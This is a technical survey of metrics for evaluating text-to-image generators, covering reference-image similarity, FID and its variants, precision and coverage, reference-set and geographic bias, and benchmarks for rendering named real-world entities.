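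Guessing would match a rater 33.3% of the time, and two raters matched each other 67.5% of the time. LPIPS and DreamSim, which cannot take the named respect into account, reached 46.2% and 50.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model that was given the question, reached 58.4%. A model that the researchers tuned on their own data came within 2.8 points of the raters' agreement with each other, but it could not fully separate one respect from another. When asked about the number of objects, it rated pairs of ducks as more similar to a reference with two ducks than pairs of other things were.

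DreamSim's drop from 96.2% to 50.5% comes mostly from the change of task, including the lower chance level. But the drop is still relevant to generated images, which usually differ from a reference in several respects at once. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) addresses the same problem in satellite and aerial images. Its 1,500 human comparisons cover five kinds of task, so a measure can't do well by handling only one kind of damage.

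### One reference image for many correct images

Even if embeddings captured everything people care about, using a single reference image would still cause a problem whenever many images are correct.

Take all the valid images for a prompt, give each an embedding of length 1, and call the average of these embeddings m. The more the valid images vary, the shorter m is. The reference image r is one random member of this set. An ideal sampler is a generator that draws its output x from the same set, with the same frequencies and without having seen r. Since the two draws are independent, its average score is

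E[x · r] = E[x] · E[r] = m · m = |m|²

Now take a generator that returns the same image x₀ every time. Its average score is

E[x₀ · r] = x₀ · m ≤ |m|

with equality when x₀ points in exactly the direction of m, which makes it the most typical image possible. With |m| = 0.7, the ideal sampler gets 0.49 and the generator that always draws the most typical picture can get 0.70. For "a dog on a sofa" that picture might be a brown dog, seen from the front, on a grey sofa. The second generator never makes a terrier on a red velvet sofa, although somebody might well have photographed one.

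The most typical image need not be valid. Any image with x₀ · m above 0.49 scores higher than the ideal sampler, and a picture of a cat in an average living room could exceed that threshold. A generator could also raise its score by producing less varied images, for instance through a higher guidance scale, without making any single image more correct.

Two image-image scores can agree closely and still both be poor for a good image that differs from the reference, because both use the same reference. *What Comes Next?* (2026) evaluates models that continue illustrated stories, with the real next page as the reference image. Across 32 configurations, DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity had a Pearson correlation of −0.98 (negative because DreamSim is a distance). But a story can continue in many ways, and the paper notes that DreamSim does not directly measure narrative continuity.

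### Using several references

If a prompt has several reference images, averaging the similarities reduces the noise but doesn't change the two expected scores, 0.49 and 0.70. Taking the highest similarity does change them.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of correct picture, any two kinds have a cosine of 0.433, and two pictures of the same kind have a cosine of 1. Then |m|² = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.433 = 0.49, as before. With K random references, the chance that at least one is of the same kind as the generated image is 1 − 0.9ᴷ, so the ideal sampler's average score is

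0.433 + 0.567 × (1 − 0.9ᴷ)

The most typical image has a cosine of 0.70 to every kind, so its score never changes.

| Number of references | Ideal sampler | Always the most typical image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The ideal sampler needs seven references to come out ahead in this example, and it would need more for a vaguer prompt. COCO supplies only one per caption. Adding references also makes it more likely that a wrong image will resemble one of them.

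### Accuracy against realism

The same conflict is well known in image restoration, where a program tries to recover an original picture from a blurred or noisy copy. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that it cannot be avoided. They call the average distance between restored and original pictures the distortion. Perceptual quality, in their sense, is how hard it is to tell the restored pictures as a group from real ones, whatever the originals were. The best quality available at distortion D is

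P(D) = min d(p_real, p_restored), subject to average distortion ≤ D

where d measures how far apart the two groups are, so lower is better. They showed that P(D) can only fall or stay level as D rises. Near the limit, a program can therefore become more accurate only by becoming less realistic.

The proof holds for any distance, so replacing PSNR with a measure based on network features does not remove the tradeoff. In the paper's experiments, though, the tradeoff tended to be milder for measures that capture meaning.

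They also calculated this tradeoff for mean squared error. The smallest possible error comes from averaging all the originals that could have produced the damaged copy, which usually gives a blurry image. A program that instead picks one of those originals at random, in proportion to its probability, has perfect perceptual quality but exactly twice the error, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB.

A caption is like an extremely damaged copy of its photograph, and a good image generator is like the program that picks at random. The same rule holds for the embedding example. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the ideal sampler's average squared distance to the reference is 2 − 0.98 = 1.02. The average for the vector m is half that, 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

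Random picking is not always the cheapest way to be realistic. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve for squared error when Wasserstein-2 distance (the least average movement needed to turn one group of images into the other) measures realism:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here D* is the smallest possible error and P* is how far the averaged pictures are from real ones. If D* = 1 and P* = 0.6, perfect realism requires an error of 1.36 rather than 2. Closing half the gap to realism raises the error only to 1.09.

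Avoiding blur does not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli showed this with a set of images in which about a tenth were blank and the rest were handwritten digits. They added heavy noise to the images and had a program return the most probable original for each. Its outputs were sharp, but more of them were blank as the noise increased, because all blank images are identical, while each handwritten digit is different. This closely resembles the generator that always draws the most typical dog.

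Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs for enlarging small pictures. Among those near the limit, the programs with the best scores against the originals had the worst scores for looking natural. They recommend always reporting one score of each kind.

### Redrawing a reference image

*Image Regeneration* (Meng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests a text-to-image generator by comparing its output with a reference image. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, describes the reference image, and the generator produces a new image from that description.

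To build the description, GPT-4V starts with a caption and adds the overall features, the objects, their relations and details of each object. A language model turns this into a prompt and several rewordings, because a generator can fail to follow a good prompt. The generator makes an image for each, and CLIP, DINOv2 and GPT-4V compare the images with the reference and select the best. The system then writes feedback on the remaining differences and revises the prompt. This repeats for four rounds, which address the overall image, style, colour and detail in turn. The generator's score is the similarity between the final image and the reference.

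Meng and colleagues tested eight generators and had users rate how well the images matched their prompts. The table shows five of them. Its last row gives the Spearman correlation with the users' ranking, calculated here from the published scores of all eight. T2I-CompBench is an image-text benchmark that covers things like colours and relations between objects.

| Generator | CLIP-I | DINOv2 | GPT-4V consistency | T2I-CompBench | Users' consistency |
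|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90.17 | 90.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 90.79 | 91.68 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90.17 | 92.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Juggernaut v1 | 93.37 | 95.27 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Juggernaut v9 | 93.79 | 95.34 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with users | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | |

CLIP-I gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL the same score, although users rated them 0.43 and 0.67. T2I-CompBench ranks XL first, while users and GPT-4V rank Juggernaut v9 first. Juggernaut v9's lead over XL is narrow, at 0.77 to 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.71 to 0.67 for users.

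The study is a weak test of image-image scores because the users compared each image with its text prompt and never judged its resemblance to the reference. This may partly explain CLIP-I's low correlation with their ratings. GPT-4V's correlation was high, so its comparisons with a reference ranked these eight generators much as the users' ratings of prompt-following did.

The description also limits the result, since a generator can't draw what GPT-4V left out. When Meng and colleagues replaced a prompt written directly from the image with one based on the longer description, Juggernaut v9's GPT-4V score rose by 7.6 points and XL's by 3.2. The gap between the two generators therefore depends on how well GPT-4V describes images and how well each generator follows long prompts.

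Another confound is that the same three measures both select and score the images. If a generator's four candidates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them will score about 2 points above the average one. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain is only half a point. All eight generators fell within 3.8 points on CLIP-I, so this difference could easily change their ranking. Meng and colleagues found that extra rounds helped XL more than Juggernaut v9, whose images were more consistent.

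They also report that asking GPT-4V directly whether an image matches its text works less well than regeneration. But the human score in that comparison averages prompt-following with visual quality. On prompt-following alone, the direct question ranks the four generators correctly, except that it swaps the top two, Juggernaut v9 and XL.

### When one reference is enough

A single reference image defines correctness when the task leaves almost no choice of output, which in the derivation means |m| is close to 1. At |m| = 0.98, the ideal sampler scores 0.96 and the most typical image scores at most 0.98, so variety lowers the score by at most 0.02.

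Chart editing comes close to having one correct result, because the data and the instruction fix nearly everything in the image. So does drawing a known scene from a known camera position, as in *MS-GS*, where a real photograph from that position shows what the picture should contain. In *CLPIPS* the target is the correct answer by definition, because the person set out to reproduce it. Blau and Michaeli name medical scans as a case where accuracy matters more than a natural look, and a realistic detail that the patient doesn't have could do harm.

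The measure still has to reflect the errors that matter. In a chart, a bar of the wrong height affects few pixels and may barely change the CLIP embedding, while an axis drawn one pixel to the left is harmless but lowers PSNR. For edited photographs, the original is a valid reference only for what should stay the same. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* lists CLIP-I, DINO similarity and LPIPS as measures of preservation, and an editor that returned the photograph unchanged would get a perfect score on all three.

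## Comparing many generated images with a set of real ones

A generator that draws every kind of dog scores lower against a single photograph than one that always draws the most typical dog. One remedy is to compare a large set of generated images with a large set of photographs, so that variety in one set can match variety in the other. The resulting score applies to the generator, not to any single image.

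### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual measure of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It relies on Inception-v3, a network that learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs and turns each image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. FID summarises each set by the average of its embeddings, μ, and by their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With r for the real set and g for the generated one,

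FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the distance between two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) with those averages and covariances. Lower is better, and 0 means that the averages and covariances are identical.

If an embedding were a single number with standard deviation σ, the formula would shrink to

FID = (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)²

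Suppose half the photographs show cats, all at 3, and the other half show dogs, all at 7. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.

| Generated images | Average | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats at 3, dogs at 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cats at 4, dogs at 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cats at 4, dogs at 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Only dogs, at 7 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Three quarters at 5, the rest split between 1 and 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

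The generator that draws only dogs gets by far the worst score, so FID penalises missing variety. In the earlier example with |m| = 0.7, the ideal sampler scores 0 under the same formula, and the generator that always draws the most typical image scores 0.60.

But you can't tell from the FID what is wrong with the images. A generator that draws both animals slightly off (cats at 4, dogs at 8) gets the same FID as one that draws them too much alike (cats at 4, dogs at 6). In the bottom row, most of the images are halfway between a cat and a dog, yet the FID is perfect because their average and standard deviation match those of the real images. Real embeddings often form several clusters or are lopsided, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out, so fitting one Gaussian to them loses information.

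Researchers usually generate tens of thousands of images, because estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers takes far more than 2,048 images. On ImageNet, the reference set is normally the generator's own training set, so a generator that reproduced its training photographs would score close to 0. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that ImageNet's validation photographs, which are real but not part of the training set, get an FID of 1.68, while many recent generators get about 1.5 or less. People can still easily tell these generators' images from photographs.

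Yang and colleagues then trained generators to lower FID directly, and one that makes each image in a single step reached 0.72. Versions trained on the embeddings of newer networks made better-looking images but had a worse FID.

### Another network or another distance

FD-DINOv2 keeps FID's formula but replaces Inception's embeddings with DINOv2's. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues recommended this in 2023 after finding that Inception's embeddings agree poorly with people's judgments of modern generators.

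FD-DINOv2 uses a new network but still fits a Gaussian to each set of images and gives a single score. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares it with Chamfer distance, which uses the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the other set. One Chamfer score measures how close generated images are to real ones, and another measures how close real images are to generated ones. FD-DINOv2 ranked a fast generator called IMM above DiT-XL/2, but DiT-XL/2 was better on both Chamfer scores (62.20 against 67.01 and 54.82 against 55.63, where lower is better).

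*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* also argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice, and that CLIP and DINO have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues propose using several networks at once. For each of six networks, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from it, then average the six ratios. Validation photographs score 1 by definition and the best generator scores 1.89, so by this measure generators still fall well short of real photographs.

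CMMD replaces both the network and the distance. It uses CLIP embeddings and the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares pairs of images and assumes no particular shape for either set:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2s²)

Here x and x′ are two real images, y and y′ are two generated ones, and k is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for different ones. The constant s sets how close two images must be to count as similar. In the toy example with s = 1, the generator of in-between animals scores 0.86, the worst of the five, and the one that draws only dogs scores 0.50. KID, an older measure, uses MMD with Inception's embeddings.

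### Precision and coverage

To find out whether a generator draws bad images or too few kinds of image, researchers use a pair of scores. Around each real image they draw a sphere in the embedding space that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere, and coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image:

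precision = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[generated image i lies in some real image's sphere]

coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[real image j's sphere contains a generated image]

M is the number of generated images and N the number of real ones. If the cats and dogs in the toy example varied a little around 3 and 7, the generator that draws only dogs would have a precision near 1 and a coverage of about 0.5. A set of images of in-between animals would get about 0 on both.

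Recall, an older metric used alongside precision, draws the spheres around generated images instead and counts the real images inside them. If a generator makes strange but varied pictures, its spheres are widely spread, and its recall can be undeservedly high.

### A perfect score for the wrong animal

None of these measures takes the prompt into account. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two images, a dog and a cat, each with its own prompt. If a generator draws a perfect cat for "dog" and a perfect dog for "cat", it produces exactly the right set of images, so its FID is 0. FD-DINOv2, CMMD, precision and coverage would also be perfect, but CLIP-T would detect the swap.

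Their own measure, cFreD, brings the prompt back in. It is the average, over prompts x, of the Fréchet distance between the real images y and the generated images ŷ that belong to that prompt:

cFreD = Eₓ[ ‖μ_{y|x} − μ_{ŷ|x}‖² + Tr(Σ_{y|x} + Σ_{ŷ|x} − 2(Σ_{y|x}^½ Σ_{ŷ|x} Σ_{y|x}^½)^½) ]

Most prompts have only one photograph, which is too few to estimate an average or a covariance. Koo and colleagues therefore treat prompt embeddings and image embeddings as jointly Gaussian, so a single linear rule fitted to the whole dataset gives the expected image embedding for any prompt.

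In the toy example, let the prompt be −1 for "cat" and +1 for "dog". Real images follow y = 5 + 2x, which gives 3 and 7, and the swapped generator follows ŷ = 5 − 2x. For each prompt, the real and generated averages differ by 4 and neither set varies around its average, so cFreD is 4² = 16. If the in-between animals have no relation to the prompt, their cFreD is 8, with 4 from the wrong averages and 4 from the wrong spread.

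Koo and colleagues tested cFreD on Parti-Prompts, where people had compared images from four generators. HPS v2 in the table is a version of CLIP tuned on people's choices between generated images.

| Generator | People's preference | FID | cFreD | CLIP score | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.8% | 31.24 | 2.98 | 32.79 | 28.63 |
| Kandinsky 2 | 46.1% | 32.08 | 3.21 | 32.62 | 28.13 |
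| Würstchen | 42.7% | 38.43 | 4.18 | 31.72 | 27.79 |
| Karlo | 29.2% | 48.40 | 5.45 | 33.01 | 26.56 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

This is thin evidence for cFreD. There are only four generators, all of them old, and FID, cFreD and HPS v2 put them in exactly the same order as people did. The differences between 0.70, 0.73 and 0.83 come only from how far apart the scores lie. (The published tables label the figures ρ², and recalculating them from the scores gives the squares of Pearson correlations for FID and HPS v2. For the CLIP score, the same calculation gives almost 0, not 0.12.)

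The reference images are a bigger problem. Koo and colleagues had no photographs for these prompts, so they used the generated image that people liked best as the reference for each one. Stable Diffusion XL won most often, so it presumably supplied many of the references. That would bring its set closer to the reference set regardless of how its images looked.

They also ran a test with real references, using 1,000 COCO captions and photographs and nine generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The human ranking came from a public leaderboard, so people had voted on images other than the ones in this test. The table gives the share of the 36 pairs of generators that each measure ranked in the same order as people did.

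| Measure | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 81% |
| cFreD | 67% |
| CLIP score | 47% |
| FID | 42% |
| FD-DINOv2 | 36% |
| CMMD | 31% |

FID ranked Stable Diffusion 2.1 first, while people ranked it seventh. The published correlations are squared, so they don't show whether a metric agrees or disagrees with people. FD-DINOv2's 0.29 comes from a correlation of about 0.54 in the wrong direction, meaning that the generators people liked more tended to be further from the photographs.

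cFreD is the only measure without training on human preferences that did clearly better than chance. But Koo and colleagues chose its two networks after comparing 43 image networks and 43 text networks on the same benchmarks, which may flatter it. For most other combinations on the COCO prompts, the supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* reports correlations between 0.00 and 0.30, against 0.33 for the published version.

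They also tried the common practice of using FID and the CLIP score together. A weighted sum of the two, tuned on the COCO data, ordered 60% of those pairs correctly but only 30% of the pairs in another benchmark.

### The same generator against six reference sets

FID measures the distance from generated images to a particular set of photographs, which researchers often inherit from earlier papers. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) tests how much the choice of set matters by comparing images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated with between 15 and 50 denoising steps, with six datasets. More steps generally gave better images, as measured by ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences.

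On two sets of faces, FID improved along with the images. On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet it got worse. MJHQ-30K fell in between.

The two groups of datasets differ in how tightly their embeddings cluster. Faces look much alike, so a slightly flawed image stands out, and FID followed precision closely on the face datasets. COCO's images are as different as buses, elephants and kitchens, and FID followed recall more closely on it, so a generator whose images became better but less varied could get a worse FID. Lee and Pak found that clustering explained 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps. That figure comes from six datasets and one old generator, but the pattern also held for KID and FD-DINOv2, so a better network or distance would not remove it.

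They advise using FID with tightly clustered sets such as faces and, for broader sets, reporting how spread out the references are. This advice is sound but limited, because most text-to-image generators are meant for open-ended prompts, for which the broader sets are more relevant.

### Real photographs that look too alike

Measures of variety depend on the network as well as on the reference set. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, tested networks with real photographs only. For each photograph in a test set, they looked up the most similar one in the training set and counted how many different training photographs turned up. If every one of N training photographs were equally likely to turn up, n lookups would find a share of

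1 − ((N − 1)/N)ⁿ

which is 63% when n equals N. Every network they tried, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, found far fewer. Judged this way, even real photographs are not diverse enough, and any score built on the same embeddings has the same defect.

The comparison slightly underrates the networks, because some photographs have more space around them in the embedding than others and so turn up more often, even if the embedding is faultless. If embeddings were single numbers, a perfect network would find only 5 in 9 photographs, or 56%. But the choice of network clearly matters. On heart ultrasound videos, using a network trained to recognise individual videos, a search with 1,277 real frames found 1,159 different training videos out of 7,465, close to the formula's figure of about 1,174.

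To correct for the shortfall, Dombrowski and colleagues use these counts to estimate what share of the training set a generator could ever reach, then divide by the same estimate for real photographs. On ImageNet, the best generator they tested reached 77%. The smallest version of the same generator reached 46%, although its coverage (0.95 against 0.97) and FID (3.79 against 2.92) were close to those of the best.

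In another test, they removed whole ImageNet classes from a set of real photographs. Their score fell roughly in line with the number of classes left. Coverage was much too high when few classes remained, and recall never rose above about 0.8 even with all 1,000 classes present.

### Photographs from different parts of the world

The choice of reference set also determines which images count as realistic. In *DIG In* (2023), Hall, Ross and colleagues computed precision and coverage separately for each region of the world. Their main reference set was GeoDE, for which residents of six regions photographed everyday objects. From it, the researchers used 180 photographs per region of each of 27 objects, and the object had to fill at least a quarter of the frame. Their other reference set was DollarStreet, whose photographers sought out poor and remote places.

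Five generators received prompts such as "car", "car in Africa" and "car" with a country's name. With GeoDE as the reference, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to have lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. For "car in Africa", the generators drew almost only boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in GeoDE's African photographs. Naming the region lowered the scores of four of the five generators. Two generators from version 2.1 of a latent diffusion model tended to score lower than the older version 1.5.

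When Hall and colleagues switched the reference images to DollarStreet, naming the region improved the scores for Africa. They think this is because DollarStreet's poorer settings and prominent backgrounds look more like the stereotyped generated images. The generators had not changed, so whether the word "Africa" helped or hurt the scores depended on which photographs represented Africa.

Even photographers' small habits affect the result. With the plain prompt "dog", the generated images were the same kind for every region, but coverage was lower for West Asia, where GeoDE has more dogs lying by grass and photographed from above. The lower coverage comes from a difference between the sets of photographs, not from a generator's bias against West Asia.

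In a follow-up, *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 judgments of GeoDE photographs and images from two generators from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. People were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs from their own region as representative of it. But outsiders were often more likely to accept stereotyped generated images, such as rural scenes and simple tools, as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia. In a survey, one participant in Southeast Asia reported checking whether a place was "classy or elegant" to decide if it looked European.

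How well a score correlates with human ratings depends on who did the rating. A score that agreed well with outsiders' ratings could be higher for stereotyped images, and this seems to happen with CLIP-T when the text is the name of a region. CLIP-T could be two to five points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia than for images of Europe or real photographs.

People's location mattered much less when they judged only similarity. People in all three regions saw a reference image and two others, and tended to choose the one that was closer to the reference in DINOv2's or CLIP's embeddings. Both networks matched people's choices better than Inception did, which supports replacing Inception, at least for the six objects in the study. Replacing it doesn't help with choosing the photographs, and Hall and colleagues say these should fit the quality that the evaluation is meant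 to measure. They also advise against reducing people's answers to a majority vote, because that hides disagreements between regions.

### Doing without reference photographs

Good reference sets are hard to collect, and the photographs in them may lack variety. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses no reference images. A language model writes questions that the prompt leaves open, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and a vision-language model answers them for many generated images. The score is higher when the answers are more evenly spread. None of 12 generators scored above 0.64 out of 1, and newer ones such as FLUX.1-dev scored lower than Stable Diffusion 1.4. One generator made round cookies 98% of the time.

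Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, applied the idea to geography, with 160,000 images from four generators showing ten things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. For a question with K possible answers,

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1)

where H is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p. Say that a question about roads has four possible answers. If 85% of the images show a paved road and each of the other answers gets 5%, H is 0.59 and the diversity is 0.27. With 25% each it would be 1.

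The vision-language model also rated how wealthy and how well maintained each scene looked, from 1 to 5. Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for wealth, while images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. FLUX.1-dev's images had the highest average for maintenance (4.73) but varied the least (0.15). The model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries concerned, with Spearman correlations of 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for maintenance.

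GeoDiv needs no photographs, but it compares the generated images with an even spread over all the answers that a language model thought of. The real world isn't evenly spread. In images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 88% of British houses were brick, and the formula lowers the generator's score for this whether or not it is close to the truth. When Basu and colleagues ran GeoDE's real photographs through the same questions, the photographs scored 0.60 for the appearance of objects, compared with 0.44 for the generated images. The 0.60 is probably a fairer target than 1, but using it requires a reference set.

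*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) still uses a reference set, but compares scores for attributes such as "eyeglasses". CLIP scores every image for each attribute by comparing parts of the image with "This is a photo of" the attribute and "This is a photo without" it. The method then measures how far the distribution of scores in the generated set is from the distribution in the training set, for one attribute or one pair of attributes at a time. It can also do this by position in the frame.

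On a set of faces, the measure ranked StyleGAN2 ahead of StyleGAN3 and two versions of a diffusion model, as FID did, but it also showed that bald heads contributed most to the diffusion models' gap. On ImageNet, it showed that the generator BigGAN nearly always drew electric guitars at an angle of about 45 degrees, while real photographs show them in many positions.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the measure detects combinations of attributes by building three sets of real faces. In sets A and B only the men wore glasses, and in set C only the women did. The distance for eyeglasses was 4.5 between A and B and 694 between A and C, while the distance for the other attributes stayed at 1.1. If A were the training set, however, a generator that never gave a woman glasses would score as well as B. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not penalise biases in the reference data.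 For positions in the frame, they suggest replacing the training set's statistics with a target that the user chooses.

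## Real places, species and facts that the prompt only names

The prompt "Photo of Bandinelli Palace" allows fewer correct images than "a dog on a sofa". The light and camera angle can vary, but a correct image has to show one particular building, a late-Renaissance townhouse in Lviv, Ukraine. The prompt names the building but doesn't describe how it looks.

CLIP-T can recognise the right palace only if CLIP's training data included captioned photographs of it. Otherwise the text embedding probably reflects little more than "palace" and an Italian-sounding surname, and any grand Florentine building would score well. VQAScore has the same problem, because it puts the name in a question to a model that may never have been trained on a picture of the building. Any score that takes only the image and the prompt depends on what its network has already learned about the palace. The alternative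 is to supply the missing information as photographs or written facts.

### Human ratings of 322 named things

*KITTEN* (2024), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Merced, covers 322 entities documented in Wikipedia, including aircraft, insects, landmarks and dishes. Its 6,440 prompts place each entity in new situations, such as "A peacock in front of Bandinelli Palace" or "Bandinelli Palace made of crystal", and only about 5% are for a plain photo.

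The researchers collected two separate sets of photographs for each entity, one for generators that accept reference images and one for judging the results. For each generated image, five raters looked at the second set and could also do their own research. They rated the image's faithfulness to the entity from 1 to 5 and said whether it followed the rest of the prompt.

Four of the seven generators worked from the prompt alone. Custom Diffusion and DreamBooth were versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on an entity's photographs, and Instruct-Imagen took the photographs as part of its input. The last column of the table gives the rating from GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model that was also shown reference photographs.

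| Generator | Photographs given | Faithfulness | Followed the rest | CLIP-T | DINO similarity | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | no | 2.51 | 72.2% | 0.338 | 0.350 | 2.39 |
| Flux | no | 2.74 | 76.9% | 0.329 | 0.380 | 2.04 |
| Imagen | no | 2.82 | 72.2% | 0.329 | 0.386 | 2.53 |
| Imagen-3 | no | 3.17 | 83.6% | 0.338 | 0.389 | 2.83 |
| Custom Diffusion | yes | 2.90 | 69.5% | 0.324 | 0.388 | 2.70 |
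| DreamBooth | yes | 3.08 | 73.8% | 0.331 | 0.412 | 2.82 |
| Instruct-Imagen | yes | 4.22 | 46.5% | 0.307 | 0.582 | 3.72 |

Instruct-Imagen drew the entities far more faithfully than the others but often ignored the rest of the prompt, because it stuck too closely to its photographs. It complied only 20.4% of the time when the prompt asked for a different material. Imagen-3 followed instructions best, but its faithfulness depended on how common the entity was, averaging 4.04 for sports, 2.31 for landmarks and 1.63 for insects.

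People rated Flux above Stable Diffusion on both following instructions and faithfulness, but Flux had the lower CLIP-T. The published percentages are consistent with 256 rated images per generator, so the 4.7-point gap in following instructions could be partly chance. Across all seven generators, the Spearman correlation of CLIP-T works out at 0.72 with following instructions and −0.33 with faithfulness. Seven generators is a small sample, but this pattern is what we would expect if CLIP-T can check whether an image shows a peacock but not whether it shows a particular palace.

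DINO similarity ranked the generators almost as people's faithfulness ratings did, with only DreamBooth and Imagen-3 swapped. It did less well on finer comparisons. The published Pearson correlations with human ratings, presumably over single images, were 0.24 for CLIP-I, 0.34 for CLIP-T, 0.51 for DINO and 0.70 for GPT-4o mini when given the photographs. One reason may be that a correct oil painting of the palace, or a correct palace made of crystal, looks unlike every photograph of the real one. An embedding comparison penalizes that difference, while a vision-language model can allow for it.

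### Newer generators and newer names

The *KITTEN* results date from October 2024, and generators have improved since, though unevenly. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test with 651 prompts that need outside knowledge, such as the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo. Gemini 3 Flash scores each image against a checklist specific to its prompt, and also gets reference images where the prompt needs them.

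| Generator | Checklist | Match to reference images | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 24.2 | 16.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 24.8 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 64.4 | 58.3 | 65.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 75.9 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to web search built into the commercial systems. Most of the generators scored about the same on 100 prompts that needed no outside knowledge, but the researchers had chosen those prompts because generators did well on them. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the widest gap in the table is in rendering text, which the researchers class as a drawing skill.

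Search can also make images worse. When an agent searched to fill every possible gap in knowledge, Qwen-Image-2's score on the 100 easier prompts fell from 70.7 to 60.4. Some of the generators' images copied too much from the pictures the search found, as Instruct-Imagen's had.

Things that are only days old are harder still. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Savanna, which pairs each of 500 new products, outfits, film posters and similar items from the news of July 2026 with a verified photograph. The score depends mainly on whether the generated entity matches the photograph. Given only the prompt, GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 out of 100 and Nano Banana 2 scored 34.9.

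A good reference is itself hard to find. Someone who searches for a club's new shirt will also get last season's, and a score based on the wrong photograph rewards the wrong shirt. Li and colleagues measure this with a confusion rate:

κ = 1 − (results that show the right thing) / (all results)

If two of eight search results are right, κ is 0.75. The researchers kept only entities with κ of at least 0.5. A vision-language model then compared the images it had accepted and grouped those that showed the same thing. The researchers dropped the entity if the model found no group or more than one. Three annotators checked all the remaining cases. Without these checks, an automatic search would often have picked a wrong reference. Even an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, found a correct reference for only 51.5% of the prompts. A small model that the researchers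 trained to read about the entity before looking for pictures reached 67.2%.

### Showing the judge a photograph

Once there is a reliable photograph, the simplest way to use it is to show it to the judge. Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *T2I-FactualBench*, collected 1,600 specific concepts, such as "Tesla Model 3" and "Mont Saint-Michel", with reference images from BabelNet, an online knowledge base. GPT-4o receives the name, the reference and the generated image. Its instructions are to learn the concept from the reference, combine that with what it already knows, and decide whether four things are right: shape (S), colour (C), texture (T) and feature details (F). Each counts as 0 or 1, and

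concept factuality = (S + C + T + F) / 4

The meaning of "feature details" depends on the category. For an animal it covers the face and limbs, and for a building the architecture and decoration.

Three people judged 300 images by the same criteria. GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with theirs, and 0.44 without the reference image. The correlation was 0.35 for TIFA, 0.28 for DINO, 0.26 for CLIP-T and 0.24 for CLIP-I.

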